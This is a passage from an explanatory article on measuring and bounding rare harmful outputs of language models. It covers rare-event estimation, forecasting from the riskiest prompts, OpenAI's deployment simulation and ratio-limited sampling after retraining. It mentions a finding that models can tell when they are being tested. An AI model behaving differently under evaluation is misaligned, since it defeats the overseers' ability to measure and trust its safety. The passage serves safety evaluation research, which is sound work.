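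Searching for prompts worked best, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But the search methods often returned exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the results using the known true rates, which no one would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment. The search methods frequently returned zero for the rarest targets, while combining activations tended to overestimate the rates, which is the less dangerous error for a safety limit.

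Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then generates variations on them and repeats the process, with a stricter requirement at each level. If one in ten passes at each of six levels, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and 1,000 samples per level are enough to produce that estimate. The estimates had less overall bias than those from combining activations, but they varied more between targets. They also depend on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's real activations.

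*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses levels in a similar way but needs only a model's responses, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long output with as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits this approach because a fairly long response is a step towards a very long one. Bromide advice may have no intermediate stages, unless a judge can score how close a harmless answer is to recommending a poison. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't estimate how often a failure would occur in real use.

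### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows a particular behaviour. They then examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

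Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The next two exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8, which gives 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

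Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to transformed elicitation probabilities. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single calculation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller test that sampled responses and searched them for a keyword.

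The actual risk can exceed a forecast, because the forecast assumes that the pattern continues. The experiments extended the pattern by at most a factor of 1,000, and the prompts always came from the same source. If 1,000 ordinary questions about salt include none about removing chloride, the ten riskiest may show only how the model handles cooking advice. A curve fitted to those ten may not account for an unusual question with a high chance of producing bromide advice.

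*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model so that the tail of its risk scores is easier to forecast. That could make testing more informative, but the failure rate can be predictable and still be high.

### From test prompts to real use

Even a large, clean test covers only the mix of prompts that developers used. Suppose a model recommends bromide half the time when someone asks how to replace chloride in their diet, and never otherwise. If one test prompt in a million asks this, the failure rate is 0.5 per million. If a diet trend raises that to one prompt in 10,000, the failure rate rises to 50 per million, or 500 failures a day at ten million responses a day, although the model hasn't changed. People who want harmful answers can cause a similar shift by repeating whatever wording works. A different system prompt, sampling setting or conversation length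 can also change the rate.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that models can generally tell when they are being tested. Their method, developed at OpenAI, replays earlier conversations with a new model to see how it would respond. The prompts are realistic, but the conversations still reflect past users and older models' replies.

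OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If all of them had been independent tests of one model and none had contained a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on that harm's rate would be 2.3 per million, or 23 failures a day at ten million responses a day. But the conversations spanned several models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. If one model accounted for a fifth of them, its limit would be 11.5 per million, or 115 failures a day.

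The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, an error of that size means predicting 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about tenfold. Using more conversations would reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to differences between past and future use. According to a forum post about the GPT-5.4 study, when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. That makes it useful for finding behaviours that are becoming more frequent, provided they are common enough to appear in the sample.

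### After further training

A test result applies only to the policy that produced the samples, and even harmless further training can make it obsolete, as the earlier results for Vicuna-7B showed.

If the new policy never gives any response more than $C$ times as often as the old one, its rate of harm on the same mix of prompts is at most $C$ times the old rate. For example, if 10,000 clean samples put an upper bound of 0.03% on the old rate and $C = 10$, the upper bound on the new rate is 0.3%.

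Training doesn't ensure that such a ratio limit holds, but developers can enforce it when the model is running. They draw a response from the new policy and accept it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; C\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

drawing again if they reject it. Suppose the old policy recommends herbs 60% of the time and bromide once in a million answers, while the new one recommends herbs 98% of the time and bromide 1% of the time. With $C = 10$, this procedure accepts every herb answer but only one bromide answer in a thousand. The final bromide rate is about 10 per million. Rejections make the true ratio limit slightly higher than $C$, because the accepted responses must again sum to one.

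In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the limit from data instead of fixing it in advance. They start with a policy known to be safe and record its responses and whether each one broke a safety rule. They reweight these records to estimate the risk under different ratio limits, then look for the loosest limit that keeps the average risk within a tolerance set by the user. The guarantee accounts for the limit being chosen from the same data. In tests on tasks including medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, moderate limits sometimes improved performance by avoiding wasted attempts.

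The guarantee assumes that the environment, including the mix of prompts, stays the same. The number of records also limits how low a risk it can certify. Ordinary conformal risk control, on which the method builds, counts one unseen outcome as having the worst possible loss. With 10,000 records and losses between 0 and 1, it can't certify an average loss below about one in 10,000, even if every record is safe.

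Enforcing the ratio limit also takes more sampling when responses are long. If small gains in consistency made a 100-token answer 14,000 times as likely, as in the earlier example, the procedure with $C = 10$ would reject that answer more than 99.9% of the time, even if it were a good recommendation of herbs.
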